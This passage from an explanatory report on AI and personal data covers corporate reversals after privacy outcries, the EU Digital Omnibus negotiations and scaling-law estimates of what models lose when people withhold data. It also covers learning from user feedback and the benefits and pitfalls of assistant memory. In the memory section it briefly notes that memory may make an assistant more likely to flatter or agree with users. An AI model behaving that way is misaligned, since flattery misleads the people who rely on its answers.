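| Zoom, August 2023 | Terms allowed AI training on customers' content | 1 day | Wording, and some practice | Yes, still in the terms in 2025 |
| Microsoft's Recall, May 2024 | Computers would record their own screens by default | 18 days | The product | Yes, still optional at its release |
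| Adobe, June 2024 | Terms seemed to allow AI training on artists' work | About 2 weeks for new terms | Wording | No retreat known |
| WeTransfer, July 2025 | Terms mentioned machine learning on users' files | A day or two | Wording | No retreat known |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | Shared chats appeared in Google searches | About a day | The product | Yes, though copies survived |
| Ring, February 2026 | Doorbell cameras could help police track people | 4 days after an advertisement | A planned partnership | No revival known |

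Zoom, the video-call company, rewrote its terms in March 2023 to claim broad rights over customers' content, including for training AI. Few people noticed until a technology blog described the change on 6 August. The next day Zoom promised not to train on calls or chats without consent, but critics pointed out that an account's administrator could consent for everyone in a meeting. On 11 August Zoom said it would not use customers' calls, chats or attachments to train AI, even with consent. It therefore gave up some data that administrators could previously agree to share, as well as changing its wording.

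Adobe and WeTransfer, a file-sending service, said they had not been training generative AI on customers' files, so the outcry changed their promises more than their practices. A promise still has some value because it makes a later policy change harder to hide, and American regulators can treat a broken privacy promise as deception.

Microsoft changed and delayed Recall, a feature that takes frequent pictures of a computer's screen so that its owner can search for something they saw earlier. Like an assistant's memory, Recall becomes more useful the more it records. Microsoft said it kept the pictures on the computer and did not train on them. Security researchers found that a preview version stored the text from those pictures in an unencrypted database. On 7 June 2024 Microsoft said that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on, and that it would add encryption. Six days later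 it postponed the release planned for 18 June. Recall came out in April 2025.

OpenAI had let people who shared a ChatGPT conversation tick a box to make it discoverable by search engines. At the end of July 2025, journalists found thousands of these conversations through Google, some of them about mental health or family problems. OpenAI removed the option and said it had given people too many opportunities to share things by accident. Everyone affected had ticked the box, which suggests that many had misunderstood it. OpenAI also worked to remove the pages from search results, but others had already copied many of them.

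During the 2026 Super Bowl, Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, advertised an AI feature that searches neighbors' camera footage for lost dogs. Many viewers saw how easily such a system could search for people. Ring then canceled a planned link with Flock Safety, whose license-plate cameras many American police forces use, citing the time and resources required. It kept the lost-dog feature.

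### Outcries that changed little

In September 2024, hundreds of thousands of Instagram users posted "Goodbye Meta AI", a message meant to forbid Meta from training on their posts. It had no legal effect, and Meta ignored it.

A better-organized protest against Meta had no more effect. On 1 October 2025 the company announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalize posts and advertisements. People could opt out only by not using the assistant. Dozens of advocacy groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission to intervene, but Meta went ahead in most of the world on 16 December, as planned.

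Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, also went ahead with its plan after criticism. In August 2025 it started asking consumers for permission to train on their chats, with the setting already switched on. Previously, it had not trained on consumer chats by default. The policy didn't apply to business customers.

Business customers can make a company more careful, because a hospital or law firm may cancel a large contract if its confidential files are at risk. Their objections don't always change what the company does, however. In May 2024, customers of Slack, a workplace messaging service, objected that it used their messages to train models that recommend channels and emoji unless an administrator opted out by email. Within days, Slack rewrote its explanation and stressed that it did not train generative AI on the messages, but it continued to train the recommendation models and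 kept the same opt-out procedure.

WeTransfer's users probably had more influence because they could switch to another way of sending files in minutes. Ease of leaving mattered less in Adobe's case, since American authorities sued the company that same month, accusing it of making subscriptions hard and expensive to cancel. The problems with Recall and the searchable chats were easy to see, because anyone could look at Recall's unencrypted database or read a stranger's conversation. AI training rarely produces such visible harm.

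Zoom and WeTransfer may have given in mainly because they had little to lose. They sell calls and file transfers, and neither needed customers' content to stay in business. Meta and the AI laboratories would have more to lose, since Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising and a laboratory can use chats to improve its main product. If this is right, public pressure will work better against companies for which AI is a sideline than against those building the most capable models.

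Six famous cases can't show how often outcries succeed, because people remember a reversal better than a complaint that changed nothing. Suppose that 10 of every 100 outcries succeed, and that journalists keep writing about 80% of the successes but only 10% of the failures. They would then write about 8 successes and 9 failures, so the success rate would look like 47% instead of 10%. The sample also leaves out companies that saw what happened to Zoom and dropped a plan before announcing it.

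### The Digital Omnibus

Europe's lawmakers are considering whether to make AI training easier. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR, the rules on cookies and several other laws. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission expects the package to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. A separate part, which delays some duties under the EU's AI Act, is already law.

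The part on personal data needs approval from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Data is not personal for a company that can't reasonably identify the person | Unchanged, with a new rule on pseudonymized data |
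| AI development and use | Article 88c confirms legitimate interest as a possible basis | Article 88bis does the same |
| Right to object | Unconditional | The GDPR's existing right |
| Sensitive data in AI training | Tolerated if residual | Tolerated if incidental and residual, with a duty to delete it when found |
| Browser settings that refuse tracking | Most websites must obey them | Dropped |
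| Asking again after someone refuses cookies | After six months | After four months |

The rule on pseudonymized data restores part of what the Council removed from the definition. As Cornelißen explains, data with the names replaced would not count as personal for a recipient who can't identify the people it describes. If that recipient passes the data to someone who can, the GDPR applies again. This could matter to an AI company that buys training data from a hospital or a bank.

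A developer that finds sensitive data, such as health records, in its training set must delete the data. If that is technically impossible, the developer must keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. Developers may not collect such data on purpose under this exception.

### A weaker right to object

The Council's version gives people less control than the Commission's in one respect. The safeguards in the Commission's Article 88c included an unconditional right to object and greater transparency, according to a note by the Council of the EU. *AI* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, reports that the Council's Article 88bis instead refers to two existing parts of the GDPR, the right to object and a company's general duty to comply. People must give a reason when they use the existing right, which Meta's 2025 objection form did not require.

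According to noyb, both rules would apply anyway, so the two references may change nothing. On Cornelißen's reading, the safeguards and the right to object would cover all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. That would benefit users of personalized assistants, who currently have no right to object to data use that their contract with the company requires. Unless negotiators make the wording clearer, courts will probably have to decide which reading is correct.

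*The Digital Omnibus and AI*, ztfr.eu's analysis of the Commission's text, describes the right to object as largely theoretical once training is over. The right would work better for personalization, where the company can quickly stop reading a user's stored data.

### How the Council changed its mind

The Council's position changed greatly in 2026. Its first compromise deleted the Commission's new definition of personal data, and a text of 15 April then rejected Article 88c. Agence Europe, the Brussels news service, reported the rejection under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But a draft of 21 May reopened the possibility. Tar and Newman (2026), in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*, found that it contained new language on legitimate interest.

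In June, supporters of reform still thought this was too little. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that the remaining reforms had mostly moved into recitals, the explanatory passages of a law, which have less force than its articles. At the end of the month, a group of states led by Germany and Poland blocked the text. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups that opposes the package, reported in *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) that some governments wanted the delay because the draft did not loosen the rules enough.

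Ireland took over the Council's rotating presidency in July and proposed the binding Article 88bis, which leaked in September. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final position. Together they have about a fifth of the EU's population, and blocking a text normally takes at least four states with more than 35% of the population.

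noyb nevertheless says that Article 88bis had Germany's support. Both accounts may be right, because a government votes on the whole package. Germany's objections concerned trade secrets, cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, and it had sent in its own proposal on AI, which noyb describes as a massive liberalization. Its vote against the package is therefore poor evidence that it wanted to protect people from AI training.

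### Arguments for loosening the rules

Supporters argue that companies need to know what the law allows. A regulator can still dispute a company's use of legitimate interest, as Meta found in 2024. A clear sentence in the GDPR would carry more weight than an opinion from regulators. Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister, said the Council's changes would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation", according to White. In March, the heads of the EU's governments had pressed for speed and called on lawmakers to keep reducing burdens on business, according to another note by the Council of the EU.

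Article 88bis would probably provide less certainty than this suggests, because a company would still have to pass the three-part test, and much of the dispute over Meta's training was about how to apply that test. Latvia raised another objection in comments published by the Council of the EU (2026), warning that special rules for AI could fragment the GDPR, which applies the same rules to every technology.

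The Omnibus is expected to save €5 billion in total, which also looks small next to the €18.1 billion a year that Demirer and colleagues estimated the GDPR costs three industries. The figures cover different kinds of cost, but they give no reason to expect that the Omnibus would remove most of the burden.

noyb expects large American companies to benefit most, because few European firms have as much data or money. This is plausible for Meta and Google, which hold decades of posts and searches. But small firms also suffer most from fixed compliance costs, so a simpler rule could help a European start-up that has little data of its own. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger. The Commission did not produce a full impact assessment, and EDRi says that the substitute Parliament has requested is limited in scope.

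### Arguments against

noyb calls Article 88bis a "digital expropriation" that would make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful. This overstates what the text does if, as Cornelißen reads it, the balancing test remains. The European Trade Union Committee for Education makes a more careful argument in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026). It fears that a law naming AI development as a legitimate interest would create a presumption that such development is valuable to society, so that judges would start the balancing with a bias toward the company. The unions also say that the leaked draft dropped the Commission's specific protections for children. The GDPR's general reference to children's interests would remain, but they consider it too vague to protect pupils whose schools use commercial software.

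Other unions worry about workers' access to their own data. According to netzpolitik.org's collection *Digitaler Omnibus*, a European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have requested their own data to defend their rights at work, and the proposal would make it easier for companies to refuse requests they consider abusive.

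Data-protection authorities took a position between the two camps. In a joint opinion in February 2026, they opposed the new definition of personal data, which the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said "would significantly narrow the concept". But according to Agence Europe, they accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI if the law included safeguards. This made them less strict about AI than the governments were for a few weeks in April.

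Little polling covers the proposal itself. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports a survey of 114 compliance professionals in Irish finance, in which 64% opposed letting companies use personal data for AI without consent, 20% supported it because it would simplify their work, and 16% expected no effect on privacy. The sample is small and doesn't represent the public, but the opposition is notable because the change is supposed to help people in their job. The noyb survey, in which two thirds of German users opposed Meta's training, covered only one company. No comparable poll is known to show public demand for looser rules.

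### Why a majority can lose

A policy can go against what most people want if they don't feel strongly about it. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation in 1965. Suppose, with invented numbers, that looser rules cost each of the EU's 450 million people the equivalent of €1 a year and bring ten companies €20 million each. The public loses €450 million, more than twice the €200 million the companies gain. But few people will spend an evening writing to a politician to save €1, while each company can hire a team of lobbyists and still profit.

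Elections don't easily correct this, because voters choose a party for its policies on taxes, migration or health care and accept its position on data protection. Campaign groups such as noyb and EDRi partly solve the problem by acting for many people at once, but they have to raise money from supporters who would benefit from their work even if they didn't donate.

The browser setting fits this explanation well. One choice in a browser would have replaced hundreds of cookie banners, and privacy groups welcomed the idea. But it would also have made refusal easy, and when Apple did that on the iPhone, it caused large losses for advertisers. Germany and France warned of harm to European business, and the Council removed the setting. EDRi notes that governments objected to this proposal because it lacked an impact assessment, but loosened other rules without one.

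The Council may have changed its position for reasons other than lobbying. Many governments believe Europe is falling behind in AI, and they could have reached the same position without hearing from companies. Businesses also lost some of what they wanted. In its statement *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complains that the Omnibus has taken a step in entirely the wrong direction.

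### What Parliament and the courts could still change

As of early December 2026, nothing in the data part of the Omnibus is law. Parliament plans to settle its position in February 2027 and must then agree a common text with the Council. It has not yet decided whether to accept any article on AI, whether people should have an unconditional right to object, or what to do about sensitive data and browser settings.

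The early signs favored privacy. Almost all of Parliament's political groups criticized the plans when the Commission came to defend them, as Ermert reported in *Digital "Omnibus*. In July, sponsors presented a draft report that would, according to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*, strengthen privacy protections and remove some of the Commission's simplifications.

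The amendments that followed suggest the opposite. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a privacy campaign website, classified more than 1,000 of them. It counted 248 amendments from the center-right European People's Party, the largest group, that would weaken privacy and 24 that would strengthen it. The Socialists proposed 25 that would weaken it and 37 that would strengthen it. These classifications are the site's own judgments, and a large number of amendments doesn't mean a large number of votes. Still, the tally suggests that a majority for stronger privacy would have to form without most of the European People's Party.

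The GDPR's history shows how quickly the politics of privacy can change. Companies lobbied hard against the Commission's 2012 draft, and members of Parliament proposed thousands of amendments. In June 2013, Edward Snowden revealed how American intelligence agencies collected data from large technology companies. Parliament approved a strong version of the law in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10. The timing suggests that the revelations helped by giving people a concrete reason to care about a law most had never heard of. A serious leak of private chats before February could have a similar effect on the Omnibus.

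If Parliament accepts Article 88bis, the EU's Court of Justice could still interpret it narrowly or strike it down. Ordinary legislation can't override the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects personal data. In 2014 the court annulled a law, by then in force for eight years, that made phone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications. It also struck down two successive arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, in cases that began with complaints by Max Schrems, who founded noyb. If a ruling against Article 88bis took about as long as the 2014 one, AI companies would have time to train many generations of models on the data.

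## How much do AI models lose when people withhold their data?

Meta persuaded the Cologne court that training on synthetic data would produce a worse model than training on its users' posts. A model loses something when people withhold their data, but one person's refusal matters much less for training than for personalization.

### What a training run loses

Researchers predict how well a language model will do by using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many smaller training runs. The best known comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained a model called Chinchilla to test their results:

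L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can fully predict what people will write. The constants A and a determine how the loss falls as the model grows, and B and b determine how it falls as the data grows.

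Suppose that a share s of the data is personal and that people withhold a share x of it. The company then has D(1 − s·x) tokens left, so the data term, B/D^b, grows by the factor

(1 − s·x)^(−b)

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated b at 0.28. Losing 10% of all data therefore raises the term by about 3% (0.9^(−0.28) ≈ 1.03), and losing 75% raises it by about 47%.

Later estimates have largely replaced that value of b. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data for 240 of the original training runs from a chart and got 0.37. The original estimate was off partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, fitted the same formula to two newer sets of runs and got 0.24 and 0.31.

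| Estimate | b | Rise in the data term if 10% is missing | Rise if 75% is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.28 | 3% | 47% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.37 | 4% | 66% |
| Videau and colleagues, first set | 0.24 | 3% | 39% |
| Videau and colleagues, second set | 0.31 | 3% | 54% |

The data term is also only a small part of the loss. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and about 1.4 trillion training tokens, so its loss under the 2024 estimates is roughly 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, where the last number is the data term. Removing 10% of the data would raise the loss by about 0.003, which the company could offset by making the model 11% larger. Removing 75% would raise it by about 0.05, and the model would have to be about 15 times as large to offset that.

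Even that probably understates the cost of a severe shortage. The Chinchilla formula treats the benefits of model size and data as independent, but Videau and colleagues found that increasing both together reduces the loss by more than the formula predicts. Extra parameters therefore help less when data is scarce, and missing data degrades a large model more than a small one.

No AI company publishes s, the personal share of its training data, so this estimate assumes it is half. If 7% of people opt out, as in the British survey of chatbot users, 3.5% of the data is missing and the data term rises by 1%. If the company instead has to ask permission and only a quarter of people agree, 37.5% is missing and the term rises by 14%. The default therefore matters far more than the few people who opt out, as it does in advertising.

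### An experiment with withheld web pages

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested how leaving out websites that object to AI crawlers affects a model. They took a large collection of educational web pages and removed every site whose robots.txt file blocked such crawlers in January 2025, which cut the collection by 8%. They then trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the full collection and another on the reduced one.

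The models did about equally well on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The average score was 42.5 with the full collection and 42.8 without the objecting sites. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, which held another 4% of the tokens, the average was 42.6. Differences this small are probably due to chance, since scores on individual tests varied by as much as five points.

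Withholding data did reduce some specialized knowledge. The model trained on the reduced collection was worse at recalling facts from tables and lists and at spotting claims altered to mislead it. In a separate experiment, leaving out text from major medical publishers late in training reduced medical knowledge.

The overall effect is small partly because other sites republish the same text. Before the removal, 0.354% of the documents contained a 50-word passage that also appeared on the New York Times website. Afterward, 0.267% still did, about three quarters as many. A person who deletes a much-quoted post may have as little success keeping it out of training. A private conversation with a chatbot usually has no copies, so refusing to share it is more effective.

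The experiment provides less evidence about the effect of losing large amounts of data, because both models trained on the same amount of text, 100 billion tokens, and only the content differed. The objectors were also publishers rather than individuals, and a larger model might have learned more from the missing pages.

### What the formula leaves out

The scaling law treats all tokens as interchangeable. Suppose a collection of 10 trillion tokens includes 100 million in a language with few speakers. If half of that language's writers withhold their text, the collection shrinks by 0.0005%, and the formula predicts no noticeable change. But the model loses half of its training data in that language. The same is true of local knowledge, such as which documents a particular town hall requires. Meta argued similarly in Cologne that it needed users' posts to learn regional customs.

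The formula also doesn't account for who refuses. Suppose half of an assistant's 1,000 users want short answers and half want long ones. If 40% of the first group share their chats but only 10% of the second do, the company sees chats from 200 people who want short answers and 50 who want long ones, and will conclude that 80% of its users want short answers. Collecting ten times as many chats in the same proportions would make the company more confident in that wrong estimate. This kind of bias is plausible, since willingness to accept personalized ads varied with age, sex and country in the survey of iPhone users.

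The closest experimental evidence comes from Meta, where Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, trained one model on conversations from 1,268 people and another on the same amount of conversation from 10 people. The model trained on more people did better on real users' requests. Losing a few individuals from a large group should therefore matter little, but losing most people of a certain kind might matter more. The experiment did not test that directly, because the researchers did not compare people who refuse to share their data with people who agree.

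### What real conversations teach

Chatbot conversations are especially useful in the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people like. Users often point out what went wrong. In WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, Jin and colleagues found that users retried an earlier request and added feedback in 27% of their messages.

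*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple way for models to learn from users' replies. Suppose someone asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The researchers show the model the complaint and have it recalculate how likely it would have been to write each word of its original answer. Words that become less likely were probably mistakes, so training makes the model less likely to use them. An unrelated reply hardly changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

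They applied this method to Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. They trained one version on 14,000 conversations selected for their useful feedback and another on 14,000 chosen at random. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
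| Hard math and coding requests (ArenaHard) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and random conversations helped less than selected ones on every test. A filter that keeps about 3% of WildChat chose the selected conversations. A company that discards 97% of its chats can easily do without chats from the 7% or 14% of people who say they have opted out, unless those people give the best feedback.

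Jin and colleagues report larger gains, but much of the improvement did not come from users' feedback. They had an AI judge compare their models' answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The starting model, Llama 3.1 8B, won 32.5% of the comparisons. It won 46.3% after training on answers it had rewritten without using the feedback, and 52.0% after training on answers it had rewritten using the feedback. Both methods used real people's requests, but the feedback accounted for only about 6 of the roughly 20 percentage points gained. Filtering mattered here too, and without it the gain over the starting model nearly vanished.

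Companies have also tested this kind of training on products in daily use. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, that suggests code as programmers type. When a programmer changes a suggestion, the system waits until the code stops changing and treats the final version as the right answer. Over five months of work on this method, the share of suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, though other changes during those months may have contributed.

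The model's training data came from people working at Tencent, but it also improved for programmers outside the company. Those outside programmers accepted 37.6% of its suggestions, compared with 25.0% for a model without this training. People can therefore withhold their data and still benefit from a model trained on other people's.

The Tencent model needed surprisingly little data. Its main training set had 50,000 corrections, while the product's more than 10,000 daily users made about 2.7 million requests a day. Most of those requests would not have produced a usable correction, but the company evidently had far more data than it used. Performance in one programming language kept improving as the researchers went from 30,000 examples to 200,000, so more data would still have been useful.

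The company behind the coding tool Cursor continuously trains its model on users' reactions. In Jackson, Trapani and colleagues' *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, it reports that it can release a new version every five hours, after collecting billions of tokens from users. In a comparison on live users, the new model's code was 2.28% more likely to stay in place, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. For a separate code-completion feature, Cursor reports 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected fewer.

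Companies value feedback enough to treat rated conversations differently from other chats. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) point out in *Position* that Anthropic, like OpenAI, may train on a conversation a user has rated even if that user has opted out. This rule lets the companies use some of the most informative conversations from people who meant to withhold them.

### Simulated users and volunteers

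A company could try to replace its users' conversations with simulated ones. Jin and colleagues simulated conversations about math problems because they had no public collection of real conversations about difficult reasoning. A simulated user told the model which step of a solution looked wrong, without giving the right answer. After the model trained on the corrected solutions, its average score on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5 to 31.8.

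This shows that simulated conversations can be useful, but they still depended on human data, because the simulated user knew where the mistakes were from human annotators' marks. Math also has right and wrong answers, whereas only the person who asked for a condolence letter can say whether it sounds like them.

Jackson and colleagues argue that a developer can almost perfectly copy the computer a coding assistant works on, but not the person who gives it instructions and changes their mind halfway through. They use real conversations for this reason, though they also have a commercial interest in defending the practice.

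Paid annotators are another substitute for users' data. Jin and colleagues measured how varied the requests were in three collections, with higher scores meaning more variety. Real conversations scored 0.865, and two widely used annotated collections scored 0.848 and 0.751. The higher-scoring annotated collection was almost as varied as the real conversations, although variety alone does not make its requests realistic.

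Companies could also ask for volunteers. WildChat came from volunteers, and 14,000 of its conversations were enough to improve several models. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users agreed, OpenAI would have 800,000 volunteers. That would be enough for much of the training described in published research, but it might be too few for a company that wants fresh data every few hours in every language and profession. The volunteers would also differ from other users.

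### What a user loses by refusing personalization

Data from volunteers can't replace a user's own data when an assistant answers questions about that user. For example, other people's calendars don't show when this user is free. Someone who refuses to share their calendar loses nearly all the benefit of an assistant that reads calendars, while the assistant works as well as before for everyone else.

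The benchmark *FinPerMA* (2026) gives a rough measure of how much AI models lose without a user's data. It tests how well models use a particular user's history, through multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Seven models scored between 0.18 and 0.27 overall without the history, and between 0.41 and 0.47 with the full history. Claude Opus 4.8 gained the least, scoring 1.5 times as high with the history, while Qwen3.7-Max scored 2.4 times as high.

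These figures come from questions for which the user's history matters, so they don't mean that memory doubles the quality of an ordinary conversation. They do show that more capable models still need that history. Without it, the models did little better than chance on the multiple-choice questions.

The improvement also depends on how an assistant stores the history. Systems that searched the original records achieved about 88% of the improvement that came from reading the full history. Systems that kept summaries or a profile achieved 54% to 79%, perhaps partly because they discarded exact wording that a later question depended on. A user who allows only a short profile may therefore keep more than half of the benefit while sharing much less.

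An assistant can also learn a person's tastes from conversation alone. Kleine Buening and colleagues let a small model adapt to a simulated user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries. An AI judge preferred the adapted model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges, and more than 95% after 200. Real users are less consistent than simulated ones, so adapting to them would probably take longer. If it takes even roughly 50 exchanges, people who delete their history every week may never benefit.

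### When memory makes answers worse

An assistant loses less when people withhold their data if it uses memory badly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators compared answers written with and without access to personal memories. They preferred the answer with memory 38.7% of the time and the one without it 41.9% of the time, and judged the rest about the same. When the researchers told the models to use memory sparingly, the share preferring memory rose to 43.3%. When they encouraged the models to use it aggressively, annotators preferred the answer with memory only 34.6% of the time and the one without it 49.3% of the time.

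The result also depended on the model. With ordinary instructions, annotators more often preferred the answers that used memory for GPT and Claude, but not for Gemini. On average, a person who switched memory off would have lost nothing in this experiment, although they might have missed a few very good answers.

This doesn't contradict the *FinPerMA* results, because most requests don't depend on the user's past. For example, knowing that a user has a cat doesn't help a model give the boiling point of water. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the overuse of memory, reports that memory systems retrieve stored facts even when they are irrelevant, and that models then give those facts too much weight. Memory may also make an assistant more likely to flatter or agree with the user, which the benchmark tests for as well.

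Knowing more about a user doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *ProTTT* (2026) describes a method that stores a user's history in extra parameters instead of rereading it for every question. The method improved a small model's results on three personalization tests, but its answers also contained more unsupported claims than they did without memory.

Personalization can change a model's answers even to questions with one correct answer. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked 800 ChatGPT and Gemini users to paste the same questions into their own accounts. When the researchers asked for company recommendations without an account, the models suggested Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% in users' accounts. The answers in users' accounts were more varied, but the researchers did not measure whether they suited the users better.

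Wang and colleagues also put simulated user histories before 514 exam questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash consistently scored lower with a history than without one. That model is now old, and newer ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant information. If so, users will lose more by switching memory off than they do today, because they will still give up useful reminders but avoid fewer bad ones.

### What other people's data reveals

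A person who refuses to share data may still be predictable from other people's data. Jin and colleagues found that 84.5% of a sample of WildChat users preferred serious, formal answers, while 4.9% preferred casual, humorous ones. An assistant that knows nothing about a new user would therefore usually be right to choose a serious tone. But it couldn't guess that a user has a nut allergy this way, so other people's data replaces only part of what the user withholds.

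Economists call this a data externality, because one person's decision to share affects somebody who had no say in it. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, show how this externality can lower the price of everyone's data. In their model, a company buys data to predict something about each person, such as their tastes. They measure how much information leaks about a person by how much the data reduces the average squared error of the company's prediction.

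Suppose two siblings, Ana and Ben, have tastes with a correlation of 0.9, and full information about either is worth €1 to a company. Ana values her privacy at €0.50, and Ben values his at €2. If each sibling's data revealed nothing about the other, the company would buy only Ana's, which would be the best outcome for the three of them together.

But Ana's data also removes 0.9² = 81% of the company's uncertainty about Ben. Refusing would protect only the remaining 19%, so Ben will sell for 0.19 × €2 = €0.38. Once Ben sells, Ana is in the same position and will accept 0.19 × €0.50, or about €0.10. The company pays about €0.48 for both people's data, less than Ana's alone would have cost. It gains information worth €2, while the siblings lose privacy that they value at €2.50.

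This depends on each sibling expecting the other to sell. If both could commit to refusing, Ben's privacy would be safe. Two siblings might manage to coordinate like this, but hundreds of millions of strangers can't. The effect would also be weak for two people with little in common. At a correlation of 0.3, Ana's data would remove only 9% of the uncertainty about Ben. But a company with data on millions of people can combine many such weak clues.

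The model gives another reason to distrust low prices as a measure of how much people value privacy. Ben accepts €0.38 although he values his privacy at €2, because he has already lost most of it. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest this could explain the privacy paradox. Their explanation fits people being resigned to losing privacy better than it fits people not caring about it, but the model is theoretical and doesn't show how much of people's behavior it explains.

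AI makes such inferences easier. Mireshghallah and Li describe models that work out a person's age or location from details that seem harmless, even if that person never used the model. In one of their examples, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Some websites ask for a pet's name when a user forgets a password, so the name could help a thief get into an account.

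Sharing data can also benefit other people. Programmers outside Tencent, for example, got a better model without contributing data. If such benefits are large, people may share too little rather than too much. *Too Much Data* finds harm only when some people value their privacy more than the company values their information. When everyone values their privacy less than the company values their information, as Ana does, the low prices shift money from users to the company but do not reduce the total benefit.

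In Acemoglu and colleagues' economic model, competition between companies doesn't solve the problem and could make it worse. They propose that an intermediary process people's data before a company sees it, removing whatever the data reveals about others. This would be hard to apply to AI training, since a language model is useful largely because it learns what people have in common. It might work better for personalization, where an assistant could learn that Ana likes hiking without using that to guess what Ben likes.

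## Do privacy rules change which AI products people get?

Privacy law can affect whether a company offers a model in a country and which features it includes. Where the law is stricter, a company can launch later, leave a feature out, or turn it off by default. Delays are the easiest of these to measure.

### How often Europe waits

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the British research organization GovAI, examined 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% of the releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

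The researchers identified 68 cases and tentatively named regulation as the main cause of 56. Nine others had causes such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The 68 seems to be the total for the two regions, with a model that was late in both counted twice, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26. Releasing 375 models in two regions makes 750 possible releases, so regulation delayed about 7.5% of them (56 / 750).

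In these percentages, a short wait counts the same as a model that never became available. The EU's longest wait for the model ranked most capable at the time was 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in 2024, though EU developers could build on that model from the first day. The UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model.

Models that handle images, audio or live video faced greater barriers than text-only models. A likely reason is that photographs and recordings often show identifiable people and are harder to clean than text. In July 2024, a month after pausing its European training, Meta said it would withhold its coming image-reading Llama models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation there. It still planned to release them in the UK.

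### Is regulation the real cause?

GovAI inferred the causes from public sources, and a company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it. According to CEPA, a think tank, many European policymakers believe companies are slowing their launches to make a political point. The companies say they are only being careful.

Meta's high rate of delays fits both views, so the counts alone can't distinguish between them. Meta has loudly criticized European regulation, so it would probably delay most if delays were a protest. But it also wanted to train on its European users' posts, which gave it more to fear from regulators than a company with no social network.

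Other evidence supports GovAI's conclusion. Google postponed its Bard chatbot in the EU in 2023 after Ireland's Data Protection Commission raised concerns, so the evidence of the regulator's involvement in that case does not depend on Google's account. Delaying a product in protest would also be expensive for a company, because European users could switch to a competitor's assistant.

The EU and the UK differ even though their data-protection laws are very similar. GovAI attributes the difference to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. Language could also explain some of the difference, since an American company can launch in Britain without translating anything.

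GovAI has no obvious financial reason to blame regulation. It states on its undated conflict-of-interest page that philanthropies and individuals fund it and that it takes no donations from for-profit organizations. But the chair of its advisory board worked at Google DeepMind when GovAI wrote the page, and Google is one of the four companies in the study. Staff with a moderate or strong conflict are supposed to withdraw from the relevant decisions.

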